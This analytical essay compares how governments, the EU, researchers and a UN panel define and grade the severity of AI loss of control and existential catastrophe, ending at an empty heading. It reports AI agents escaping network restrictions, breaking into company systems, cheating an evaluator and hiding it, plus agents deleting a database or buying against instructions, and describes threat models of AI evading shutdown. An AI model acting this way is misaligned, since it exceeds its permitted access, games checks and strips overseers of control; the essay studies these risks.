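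A UK government paper reports that many experts think loss of control "could be permanent and catastrophic". "Permanent" describes how long it would last, and "catastrophic" presumably describes how bad it would get. The paper states a condition only for a catastrophic outcome. AI systems would have to gain, or be given by people, some control over systems with significant impacts, such as military or financial ones. Like the "criticality" factor in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, this condition concerns what an AI system controls rather than what happens to people afterwards.

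The paper's discussion of risk never defines "catastrophic" and doesn't use the word "existential". Its introduction names a different "overarching risk", a loss of trust in AI that would "permanently deny us and future generations" the benefits of the technology. This resembles the way Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord measure existential catastrophe, by comparing the future people get with the one they could have had. But it is hard to see why the loss would be permanent, since distrust, unlike extinction, can be reversed.

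### What an existential threat would require

The second paper, the Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), uses the word "existential". The office advises ministers on scientific evidence and consulted more than 50 experts for the paper. The main text doesn't define existential risk, and it lists pathways to "catastrophic or existential risks" without distinguishing between the two.

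The paper is clearer about what AI systems would have to do to pose an existential threat. According to the summary, they would have to stay ahead of people's safeguards, take control of critical systems and have some way to prevent a shutdown. According to the body, people might give a model this control, and the damage could be indirect, for instance through a war that followed from the AI's actions. The AI wouldn't need a dangerous goal either, because the harm could be a side effect.

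The Government Office for Science then describes three pathways:

- **Misalignment.** A highly autonomous, self-improving system pursues its goals in a way that harms human interests.
- **Single point of failure.** One company gains a technical lead, and its model ends up controlling several key systems, or underlying the models that do. The systems then fail in unexpected ways.
- **Overreliance.** People give AI more control over critical systems until they depend on it irreversibly, without fully understanding it. When it fails, they cannot contain the results.

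In the body of the paper, the danger depends on a system avoiding correction or shutdown only in the case of misalignment. In the case of overreliance, the off switch might work, but people would be unable to use it because their food supply and hospitals ran on the system. The summary therefore describes the danger more narrowly than the body does on this point. It is broader on another, because it includes misuse among the possible causes of an existential threat, while the matching sentence in the body mentions only misalignment and inadequate control.

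The paper also does not describe how these pathways end. Overreliance could lead to mass death when the food supply fails, a collapse from which survivors recover, or comfortable dependence that lasts forever. The paper does not specify which of these outcomes counts as existential.

### "Highly unlikely"

The Government Office for Science concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI. This cautious wording gives no probability, and it would be true of many things that nobody can disprove. Many experts consider the threat "highly unlikely", according to the paper's summary, and see a "very low likelihood" with few plausible routes, according to its body.

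The third paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, includes a yardstick that assigns percentages to phrases about likelihood. "Highly unlikely" means 10–20%, and "remote chance" means anything up to 5%.

The Government Office for Science was reporting experts' opinions, and the experts probably used the words in their everyday sense. The passage was apparently meant to reassure, but a civil servant who applied the yardstick would take it to mean that many experts put the chance of an existential threat at 10% or more. If the threat were extinction, a 10% chance would mean 0.1 × 8 billion = 800 million expected deaths.

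### Five versions of 2030

*Future risks of frontier AI* also contains five scenarios for 2030 to help policymakers test their plans. The Government Office for Science left out new government interventions and deliberately excluded scenarios that were largely benign.

| Scenario | What goes wrong by 2030 | Main kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Freely available AI agents cause accidents and enable attacks on infrastructure; terrorist groups try to develop bioweapons | Physical harm and disruption |
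| AI disrupts the workforce | AI works as its operators expect, but jobs disappear in some sectors | Unemployment, poverty and inequality |
| AI "Wild West" | Criminals and hostile states use many moderately capable systems for fraud, voice cloning and espionage | Financial loss, loss of privacy, unrest |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | Life improves for many, but nobody can fully test a system badged as AGI (artificial general intelligence) | Possible future catastrophe |
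| AI disappoints | AI makes errors and falls short of expectations, and investors leave | Missed benefits |

The scenarios describe different kinds of harm. In the workforce scenario, many users consider the technology safe, but people still end up poorer. In the "Wild West", very many people each suffer a fairly modest harm, while the unpredictable AI agents cause fewer but more dangerous incidents. The office doesn't rank these outcomes, and three of the five scenarios offer little basis for a ranking by deaths.

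The knife-edge scenario is the hardest to grade. People in it live rather well, as employers introduce shorter working weeks and AI helps to solve large health problems. But it could also be the worst of the five scenarios, because the new system may be able to improve itself and evade its safeguards, and some researchers fear "catastrophic consequences". Its rank relative to mass unemployment depends on whether the grade reflects how people live in 2030 or what might happen next. The narrative ends before it is clear whether a catastrophe follows, so none of the five scenarios describes one that has already happened.

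### A shorter horizon, and the Bletchley Declaration

The paper on generative AI looks only about eighteen months ahead and doesn't discuss loss of control or existential risk. It draws on intelligence assessments, according to both the paper itself and the UK government's announcement of all three papers, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Neither document names a department as the paper's author.

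Of the three papers, only this one ranks its risks. The UK government judged digital risks, such as cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images, to be the most likely risks up to 2025 and to have the highest impact. It expected political risks, such as the manipulation of populations, to grow to match them. Physical risks would probably rise as AI spread into infrastructure.

The paper also mentions chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and a successful attack with one could kill far more people than a fraud. Ranking digital harm first makes sense because the authors were estimating impact within a short period, during which terrorists would still have trouble obtaining materials and equipment. The grade therefore depends a good deal on likelihood, and it does not mean that fraud is worse than a biological attack.

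The same paper defines safety and security as the "protection, wellbeing and autonomy" of civil society and the population. People lose autonomy in Outcome C, but the rest of the paper makes little use of this part of the definition.

At the summit, 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The word "even" ranks catastrophic harm above serious harm, which makes this a rough severity scale with two levels and no defined boundary between them. The phrase also divides harm by whether someone intended it, but it doesn't specify whether people would die, lose their freedom or suffer for a long time.

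### The National Risk Register

"Catastrophic" has a definite meaning elsewhere in the British government. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. It covers 89 risks, including pandemics, floods and terrorist attacks, and scores most of them from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact. Impact here means roughly what this account calls severity and scale together. The register gives these thresholds as examples:

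| Level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The small overlaps between the casualty bands are in the original. Casualties include illness, injury and effects on mental health.

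The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* replaced this edition in July 2026. Its thresholds appear to be the same. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a "moderate" risk in the new register as one with up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds, which matches level 3 above.

Deaths and casualties belong to one of seven dimensions of impact, human welfare. The others are:

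- behaviour, including public outrage;
- essential services, such as healthcare, energy, food and government services;
- the economy;
- the environment;
- security, including the police, armed forces and borders;
- international impacts, such as damage to the UK's foreign relations and violations of international law.

Assessors score each of the seven dimensions from 0 to 5 for the scope, scale and duration of the harm, then combine the scores into one. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes the combined score as driven by the most severe consequences across the dimensions. The score therefore takes into account how long the harm lasts, as well as several losses other than death.

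The assessors apply all this to a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version of an event after they discount highly unlikely variations. They estimate the chance that it will happen at least once within two years for malicious acts, or within five years for accidents and natural hazards. The period for malicious acts is shorter because, according to the guide, those threats can change much more quickly.

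This method would be awkward to apply to loss of control, because the same behaviour could fall under either horizon. If an AI system resisted shutdown on a terrorist's instructions, the two-year horizon would presumably apply. If it resisted because its training had gone wrong, and nobody had intended harm, the five-year horizon would seem to apply.

### Why AI has no score

The scale applies only to *acute* risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. The government treats AI as a *chronic* risk, a continuous problem that gradually erodes the economy, national security or people's way of life. It has done so since at least 2023, when its *Risk assessment methodology* listed AI alongside climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime.

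The UK government's 2025 register lists 26 chronic risks under seven themes. One of these risks, under technology and cybersecurity, is the "use and capability" of AI. The analysis behind the list was still classified when the register came out. The Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science later published the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a companion to the register that sets out these risks.

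The register gives chronic risks no impact level, on the grounds that their systemic and enduring nature makes the usual estimates of probability and impact less effective. This reasoning has some merit, because nobody can say what day a country's trust in its news collapsed, or give a two-year probability for it. Oddly, though, a harm that lasts longer scores higher only until it becomes so continuous that the government classes it as chronic and stops scoring it.

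The 2025 register says AI could, for example, increase misinformation and, "if handled improperly", reduce economic competitiveness. These examples are mild compared with the existential threat that the government's science office had declined to rule out fifteen months earlier.

AI can still affect the scores indirectly. The register is used to plan for the common consequences of emergencies, whatever their cause, so deaths from a pathogen designed with AI would count under a biological attack or a pandemic. If an uncontrolled AI system shut down the electricity grid, that would count as a power failure. In the 2026 edition, the UK government also requires the departments responsible for acute risks to show how chronic risks such as AI make them worse. Its guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can automate and make easier for less skilled attackers. Any resulting increase would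 be recorded in the score for the attack, and AI would still have no score of its own.

### The four test outcomes on the register's scale

Suppose the government did score AI outcomes directly. Setting likelihood aside, the four test outcomes would come out roughly like this:

| Outcome | What the scale would register | Likely level |
|---|---|---|
| A, if the attack is in the UK | A million deaths, 1,000 times the threshold for level 5 | 5 |
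| A, if the attack is abroad | Mainly international impacts and effects on British trade and security | Uncertain |
| B | The death of everyone in the UK, about 69 million people | 5 |
| C | No deaths; perhaps no casualties or economic cost | Uncertain, possibly very low |
| D, if the sufferers include people in the UK | Mass casualties, including harm to mental health | 5 |
| D, if the sufferers are animals or digital minds | Nothing under human welfare | Uncertain, possibly none |

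Level 5, the top of the scale, covers any event that kills more than 1,000 people. COVID-19, which killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, is at that level, and so is the national power failure in the register. An attack that killed a million people would also be level 5, as would the extinction of humanity.

The government could easily fix this by adding levels. The upper limits for deaths at levels 1 to 4 are 8, 40, 200 and 1,000, each five times the one before. If that pattern continued, level 5 would end at 5,000 deaths, COVID-19 would be at level 8 and Outcome A at level 9. The death of everyone in the UK would be at level 11 and the death of everyone on Earth at level 14.

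Stopping at five makes practical sense because the register is mainly for people who plan emergency responses. Most of what they can do, such as stockpiling medicine and training volunteers, is much the same whether they expect 5,000 deaths or 500,000, and they don't plan responses to extinction. The method would probably exclude Outcome B as a highly unlikely variation before anyone scored it.

The ceiling matters more when ministers use the same chart to set priorities. The lowest likelihood level covers anything below 0.2%. A 0.1% chance of 1,001 deaths would appear in the same square as a 0.1% chance of killing everyone in the UK, though the first amounts to about one expected death and the second to 69,000.

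Adding levels to the scale wouldn't improve how it grades outcomes abroad, because the UK government scores mainly domestic impacts, even when an event happens in another country. It gives a "nuclear miscalculation" that doesn't involve the UK or its allies an impact of 4, one level below the failure of the British electricity network. This order is sensible for planning how to keep British hospitals open, but it would be very strange for comparing disasters by their harm to humanity.

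They would not help with Outcome C either. If the AI systems in charge kept services running and the economy growing, most of the seven dimensions would register no harm. Public outrage might raise the behavioural score for a while, but the outrage would fade if people grew used to their situation or came to like it. The register's introduction lists "sovereignty" among the things that risks can threaten, yet none of the dimensions measures it directly. The nearest entry in the 2026 edition is a new acute risk about interference in democracy, which covers attacks on a system of self-government that the country still has.

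Outcome D shows the opposite problem. Vast human misery would easily reach the top level, because casualties include mental illness, but so would 2,001 casualties who recovered within a year. If the sufferers weren't human, the scale might not count their suffering at all. The register gives a major outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease an impact of 4, but it doesn't score animal suffering, so the 4 must come from effects such as costs to farmers and damage to trade.

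### Statements since 2025

Other parts of the government have used stronger words about AI. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, described a worst case in which unintended AI behaviour leads to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Like the 2023 discussion paper, it used one word for how bad the outcome would be ("catastrophic") and another for how long it would last ("irreversible"). It didn't give a threshold for either, and it measured trends in AI capabilities, which bear more on likelihood than on severity.

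In June 2026, the Government Office for Science replaced its original five scenarios with five new ones in *AI 2030 Scenarios*: Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* reports that one of the paper's key findings is that AI could "cause serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention".

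The phrase has the same structure as the one in the Bletchley Declaration, but with "existential" in place of "catastrophic". It is more direct than the office's 2023 finding that nobody could rule out such a threat, although "potentially" keeps some of the caution. Like the 2023 paper, this paper carries a notice that it isn't a statement of government policy. The new National Risk Register, published a month later, still listed AI among the risks without a score.

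## Severity scales from the EU, the UN panel and researchers

The UK government has a severity scale but doesn't use it for AI. More direct attempts to grade AI outcomes, or at least to separate the worst from the rest, appear in an EU code for AI companies and in work by a team at Apollo Research, a survey group from MIT and the University of Queensland, and a UN scientific panel. An outcome near the top of one scale can be missing from another.

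### The EU Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that AI companies can sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, with Bengio chairing one of the working groups, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for companies whose models are advanced enough to pose systemic risks.

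The Code defines loss of control as risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The loss doesn't have to last. The case of the AI agent that deletes a hospital's patient records before the staff switch it off arguably meets the EU definition, because the staff could stop the agent but couldn't direct it. It doesn't meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, because the path to regaining control was clear.

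Taken literally, the EU definition would cover incidents that have already happened. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, also known as *The Loss of Control Playbook*. A coding agent wiped a production database after being told not to change anything, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. They doubt that the drafters meant to include such cases. The Code lists loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on a model, and one unwanted purchase meets neither condition.

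Beyond the AI Act's basic definition of a systemic risk, an appendix to the Code lists six features that strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic, though none is compulsory. Three describe what happens once the harm begins:

- **Speed.** The harm may arrive faster than people can respond to it.
- **Cascading effects.** It may set off other systemic risks or make them worse.
- **Irreversibility.** Its effects may be permanent, or take extraordinary effort to undo.

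The other features are that the risk grows with a model's capabilities and with the number of people the model reaches, and that a few people or events can cause disproportionate damage.

This is a good list of what can make a harm worse, and it treats persistence separately from size. But the features don't produce a severity grade. The case for calling a harm systemic is stronger if the harm is permanent, but the Code has no category above systemic.

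The companies grade each systemic risk themselves. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can choose the format. It can be a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix of likelihood and impact in words, or a matrix with percentages on one axis and euros of damage on the other. Two companies could give the same risk different grades and both comply. A company that measured severity in euros would also struggle to grade Outcome C, in which everyone lives but humanity permanently loses its say over its own future.

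The deadlines for reporting serious incidents look more like a ranking. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The order presumably reflects how soon the authorities need to act rather than how bad the harm is. A power cut, for example, may still be going on when the company reports it.

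The Code is more unusual in the kinds of harm it covers. Companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks and consider a set of examples that includes concentration of power and risks to non-human welfare.

Those two examples are relevant to the hardest test outcomes. Concentration of power covers the version of Outcome C in which a dictator rules through obedient AI systems. The Code also covers Outcome D, a vast population living in misery, even if no human suffers, because "non-human" plainly includes animals and, taken literally, digital minds. The obligation is weak because a company can consider these risks and conclude that its model doesn't pose them. Outcome A, the attack that kills a million people, and Outcome B, human extinction,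 would mostly fall under the four compulsory risks, and the Code doesn't rank extinction as worse than the attack.

### Twelve scenarios with a price

Charlotte Stix and her colleagues work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies to find out what researchers mean by loss of control. They looked for scenarios, meaning passages with enough causal detail to explain how an outcome came about, and found 40 that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of those described an outcome concrete enough to put a price on.

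Stix and colleagues plotted the 12 on a graph with two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the AI system and anything it has set off, such as an epidemic. Persistence doesn't include how hard it is to repair the damage afterwards.

Both axes run from 0 to 100, and money is the measure for both. The argument is that disasters tend to cost more when they hurt more people and when they take longer to stop, and there is research on power cuts, heatwaves, wars and banking crises to support this. The formula is:

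score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A base-10 logarithm counts factors of ten, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. The logarithm of 550 trillion is about 14.74. A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100, so each tenfold increase adds about 6.8 points.

In one of the 12 scenarios, for example, an AI system copies itself to data centres around the world, then helps terrorist groups to release biological weapons, "throwing the world into chaos". That description includes no dollar figure, so Stix and colleagues assumed a pandemic about as costly as COVID-19. They averaged two existing estimates, $13.8 trillion and $15 trillion, to get $14.4 trillion. The logarithm of 14.4 trillion is about 13.16, and 100 × 13.16 ÷ 14.74 is about 89.

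Putting the other estimates into the same formula gives these scores:

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system steals billions of dollars and uses the money for bribes | $3 billion | 64 |
| An AI email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion | 66 |
| AI systems cause rolling blackouts in the US and EU | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| AI-directed forces draw the US and China into conflict | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
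| A security AI paralyses American hospitals, ports and infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| A pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| Shutting down an AI-run economy causes a depression | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| A pandemic kills 25–35% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

The graph plots severity against persistence but uses the same number for both in each scenario. Stix and colleagues couldn't calculate separate costs for persistence, so they reused the severity estimate because they considered the two roughly equivalent for these cases. All the points therefore lie on a diagonal line, and the graph gives no more information than a list of the estimates would.

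In the original story behind the depression scenario, the shutdown leads to "decades of economic dislocation". Those decades make the scenario persistent, but they don't affect its persistence score. Stix and colleagues estimated the loss as a 15% fall in world output, equal to the fall in the first three years of the Great Depression, and they acknowledge that this is probably an extremely conservative estimate.

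Money is also a poor measure of suffering. For the email assistant, Stix and colleagues assumed that an extra 1% of American adults, about 2.74 million people, would develop an anxiety disorder. They multiplied this number by $2,305, the average extra medical cost per person per year. The result covers the cost of treating anxiety but not the distress it causes, so the score would fall if fewer of these people could afford a doctor.

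The dollar value assigned to a life affects the scores even more. Stix and colleagues used $50,000, from a 2004 book by Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar. At that value, the million deaths in Outcome A cost $50 billion and score 73, only seven points above the email assistant. American government agencies use a figure closer to $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, Outcome A scores 89 and extinction scores about 115, above the scale's intended maximum of 100.

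A logarithmic scale makes sense when the costs range from billions to hundreds of trillions, but it puts the worst outcomes close together. Killing about 30% of humanity scores four or five points below extinction, the same gap as between a theft of $3 billion and one of $14 billion. Derek Parfit saw a vast difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Pricing the two wars by the number of deaths puts them about three-hundredths of a point apart.

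### Deviation, Bounded and Strict

Stix and colleagues divide the line into three classes:

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain, such as the wiped database.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that do great damage and are hard to contain, but not impossible. Eight of the 12 scenarios are here.
- **Strict loss of control** covers events that are maximally severe and permanent. The other four are here.

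The boundary between Deviation and Bounded comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security led in 2011. The department counted an earthquake, flood or attack on physical infrastructure as a national-level event if it caused at least $100 million in losses, and a cyberattack on data if it caused at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues chose the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion, which scores 62.

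All 12 scenarios are above this line. Stix and colleagues infer that researchers don't use "loss of control" for smaller events, and they drop Deviation from the rest of their analysis. This is a reasonable convention, and it would keep officials from raising the alarm whenever a chatbot misbehaves. But 12 scenarios are rather thin evidence of what the term means, and people who write about the dangers of future AI tend to choose large disasters because small ones don't need a scenario to explain them.

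At the other end, Stix and colleagues borrow the idea of existential catastrophe, citing Toby Ord among others. They describe it as the point at which humanity "loses control over its future in an absolute sense", which fits Outcome C very well. They found no figure in the literature for where existential catastrophe begins, so the line on the graph is only illustrative. All four scenarios beyond it end in extinction. Stix and colleagues set the cost by averaging Posner's $600 trillion for the lives lost and $487 trillion, the total wealth in the world.

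In practice, the top class means extinction. A footnote excludes human disempowerment from the scope of the work because of its "uncertain nature". A method that needs a price for every outcome is poorly suited to grading a future in which people stay healthy and prosperous but no longer decide anything.

Disempowerment is still in the data, but it is counted as extinction. One of the four extinction scenarios comes from a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung on the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which he defines as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees. Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment, so Stix and colleagues counted the scenario as extinction. They did the same with a paper by Joseph Carlsmith, another philosopher, who calls extinction "one salient route" to disempowering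 people. Both philosophers wrote about a broad category that includes Outcome C, but the graph shows their scenarios only as Outcome B.

Excluding disempowerment is a large omission because it is the main concern for some researchers. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies methods from safety engineering to AI, contrasts two pictures of loss of control: a powerful system suddenly breaking out of a developer's laboratory, and people gradually losing power as society depends more and more on AI. A graph that leaves out the second can't show how the two compare.

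Scoring Outcome C with this formula would give strange results. If the loss of human power cost the economy nothing, C would have no score, because zero has no logarithm. If it cost a few thousand dollars, C would fall in the class for events that are easy to contain, even though it is permanent by definition. Outcome D has a similar problem if the misery costs the economy little, and an economy that ran on the labour of suffering minds might even record a profit. Stix and colleagues mention other possible measures, such as the effect on people's health or wellbeing. Either would capture human misery directly, but not a loss of power that people didn't mind.

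### What the 2026 report has in common with the Playbook

Stix was also in the writing group for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which came out less than three months after the Playbook. Its discussion of loss of control leaves out the scores, the dollar threshold and the three classes, but includes two other ideas in slightly different forms.

Stix and colleagues pointed out that the 2025 definition of loss of control was unclear. Its phrase "no clear path to regaining control" might or might not cover cases in which people could regain control, but only with extreme difficulty and at great cost. The 2026 chapter's new wording, "extremely costly or impossible", does cover them. With that change, most of the Bounded class would count as loss of control.

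The other is a way to limit the danger without knowing exactly which capabilities cause it. The Playbook recommends considering a system's *deployment context* (what people use it for and where), its *affordances* (the resources through which it can affect the world) and its *permissions*. The 2026 report names criticality, access and permissions as the features that influence how severe a loss of control could be. The lists are similar enough to suggest a connection, although others among the report's many contributors may have had the same idea. If there was a connection, the report adopted the practical advice but not the grading.

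### Ten kinds of harm

While Stix and colleagues converted every harm into money, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) kept ten kinds of harm separate in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which people see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then change their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025.

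The 24 risks came from an existing classification and ranged from discrimination and scams to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

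A table told them what each level meant for each kind of harm. Three of its ten columns, slightly shortened, look like this:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | No impact, or minor violations |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
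| 3, substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

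The other columns cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, discrimination, human and civil rights, and privacy. An outcome can count as catastrophic under any one of the ten columns.

The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, and 18% for the centralisation of power. Five risks stayed above 10% with pragmatic efforts to reduce them: those three, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

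By the study's definition, a loss of $100 billion is catastrophic even if nobody dies. Axios' news story about the study, *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, presented the main result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", which could lead readers to assume that every catastrophe counted involves deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have focused on one kind of harm at the expense of others, perhaps because money is easier to count. The percentages therefore don't show how much of the expected catastrophe consists of deaths.

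The threshold also makes a big difference. Forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Part of the gap may come from who answered, since specialists in a danger often give higher probabilities than professional forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Still, one would expect a disaster that kills a million people to be much more likely than one that kills 800 million.

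Saeri and colleagues also report a mean severity for each risk, from 1 to 5. Averaging treats the step from level 4 to level 5 as equal to the step from minor injuries to severe ones. An expert who is certain of level 4 gets the same mean as one who is split evenly between levels 3 and 5, even though the second puts the chance of a catastrophe at 50%. The top five risks have nearly the same mean, from 3.44 to 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe range from 12.8% to 21.5%.

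### How the survey's scale treats the test outcomes

Outcome A is on the border of the top level. Exactly a million deaths counts as "severe" and anything above that as "catastrophic", but the economic damage would almost certainly put Outcome A in the top level anyway. Outcome B is also in the top level, which the table defines to include both human extinction and any death toll above a million.

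Outcome C fits this scale better than any scale based on deaths or money. The top level includes "authoritarian lock-in", one step above "authoritarian takeover", and the difference seems to be partly permanence. An expert could reasonably apply the same description to rule by AI systems, or use the rights column, where the top level includes the complete abolition of rights. A future in which nobody dies can therefore be rated catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths rather than one million, but their scale has no higher level for it.

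The environmental column distinguishes reversible from irreversible damage and puts the extinction of a species at level 4. The other columns mostly grade harm by its size rather than how long it lasts. This is understandable given the five-year horizon, since nobody could observe by 2030 whether a harm would last for centuries.

The level of outcome D depends on who suffers. Human misery on that scale would surely involve a global catastrophe for human rights, so it would reach level 5 like the other outcomes. The table doesn't cover animals, and Saeri and colleagues say their study probably undercounts risks to them.

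One of the 24 risks was "AI welfare and rights", which MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's summary page, defines in terms of the treatment of "potentially sentient AI entities". But none of the ten kinds of harm had AI systems as victims, and the instructions told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". Many found this hard, and several wrote that their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than a view of the risk. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of the main figures and put the data in the supplement. They warn that its low ratings don't mean experts consider it unimportant.

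The experts' written comments suggest that an average of their scores would have been hard to interpret even with a suitable scale, because the experts disagreed about who the victims would be. One thought it overwhelmingly likely that the risk was "nothing", but added that if AI systems could suffer, people might instantly cause suffering "many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming ever put together". That comment comes very close to describing a suffering risk, and it is the study's clearest description of Outcome D. Another expert was more concerned that people would make harmful decisions because they wrongly believed AI systems had welfare. A third listed the neglect of AI welfare among their three greatest worries.

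### The UN panel and the 2026 incident

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members from all regions of the world, and Bengio is a co-chair. The panel issued a preliminary report in July 2026 and its first thematic brief, on the risk of losing control of AI agents, in September.

People have lost control of an AI system when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it, according to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release about the brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. This wording is much closer to the EU's than to the International AI Safety Report's. It sets no condition about recovery, so a temporary loss of control counts. Bengio had a leading role in all three documents, but they differ on whether a loss of control has to be permanent.

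The brief is about a real case from May to July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and no human directed the individual steps.

Whether the case counts as loss of control depends on the definition. It arguably met the panel's and the EU's definitions while nobody was reliably constraining the agents. It doesn't seem to meet the International AI Safety Report's, because people stopped the activity. On the Playbook's scale, it would be a Deviation unless it cost more than $1.4 billion. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's summary of the brief, cautiously calls the incident a warning of "one possible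 route" to loss of control.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI separates what happened from what might happen later. According to Bengio, researchers have long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if its goals conflict with theirs, it is capable enough to act on those goals, and nothing around it prevents this. All three conditions were present in the summer of 2026. The panel then considers how the same mechanisms could lead to more serious harm with more capable agents, but it doesn't predict severe loss of control or estimate its probability or timing. It doesn't find this uncertainty reassuring, because stopping one incident doesn't prove that people could stop the next.

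This is a sensible way to handle a single case. An incident that ended with damaged computer systems is evidence about how agents behave, but much weaker evidence about how bad a more serious incident would be. However, the word "severe" implies a second level of loss of control, and the press release and summary give no threshold for it. Each of the four test outcomes could follow from a loss of control in the panel's sense, but the definition would not distinguish them from each other or from an agent that ignored its instructions for ten minutes. It would also not cover outcome C under a human dictator.

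Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to the term "loss of control" in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the panel treats the incident mainly as a failure to align the model, when it was a company's failure of oversight. They say the term turns corporate misbehaviour into a technical mystery and distracts from legal liability, which has a long record of dealing with companies that cause harm.

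The panel had partly anticipated this. Its press release describes neglected cybersecurity as the "default interpretation and immediate lesson", then raises the "more insidious" possibility that training leads agents to adopt goals of their own. Both explanations can be true, but the severity grade depends on which was the main problem. If it was poor security, better security should limit the damage next time, and the incident belongs with other expensive corporate failures. If it was the agents' goals, more capable agents could get around the new safeguards, and the damage in 2026 would be a poor guide to the worst that could happen.

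## How joint drafting shapes the wording

More than a hundred people contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and they disagree about whether AI could end humanity. That disagreement could explain the vagueness of a phrase like "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity", but so could pressure from governments or a shortage of research. The drafting rules are public, so it is fairly easy to work out who had the power to change the wording, but much harder to find out who used that power.

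### Who decides the text

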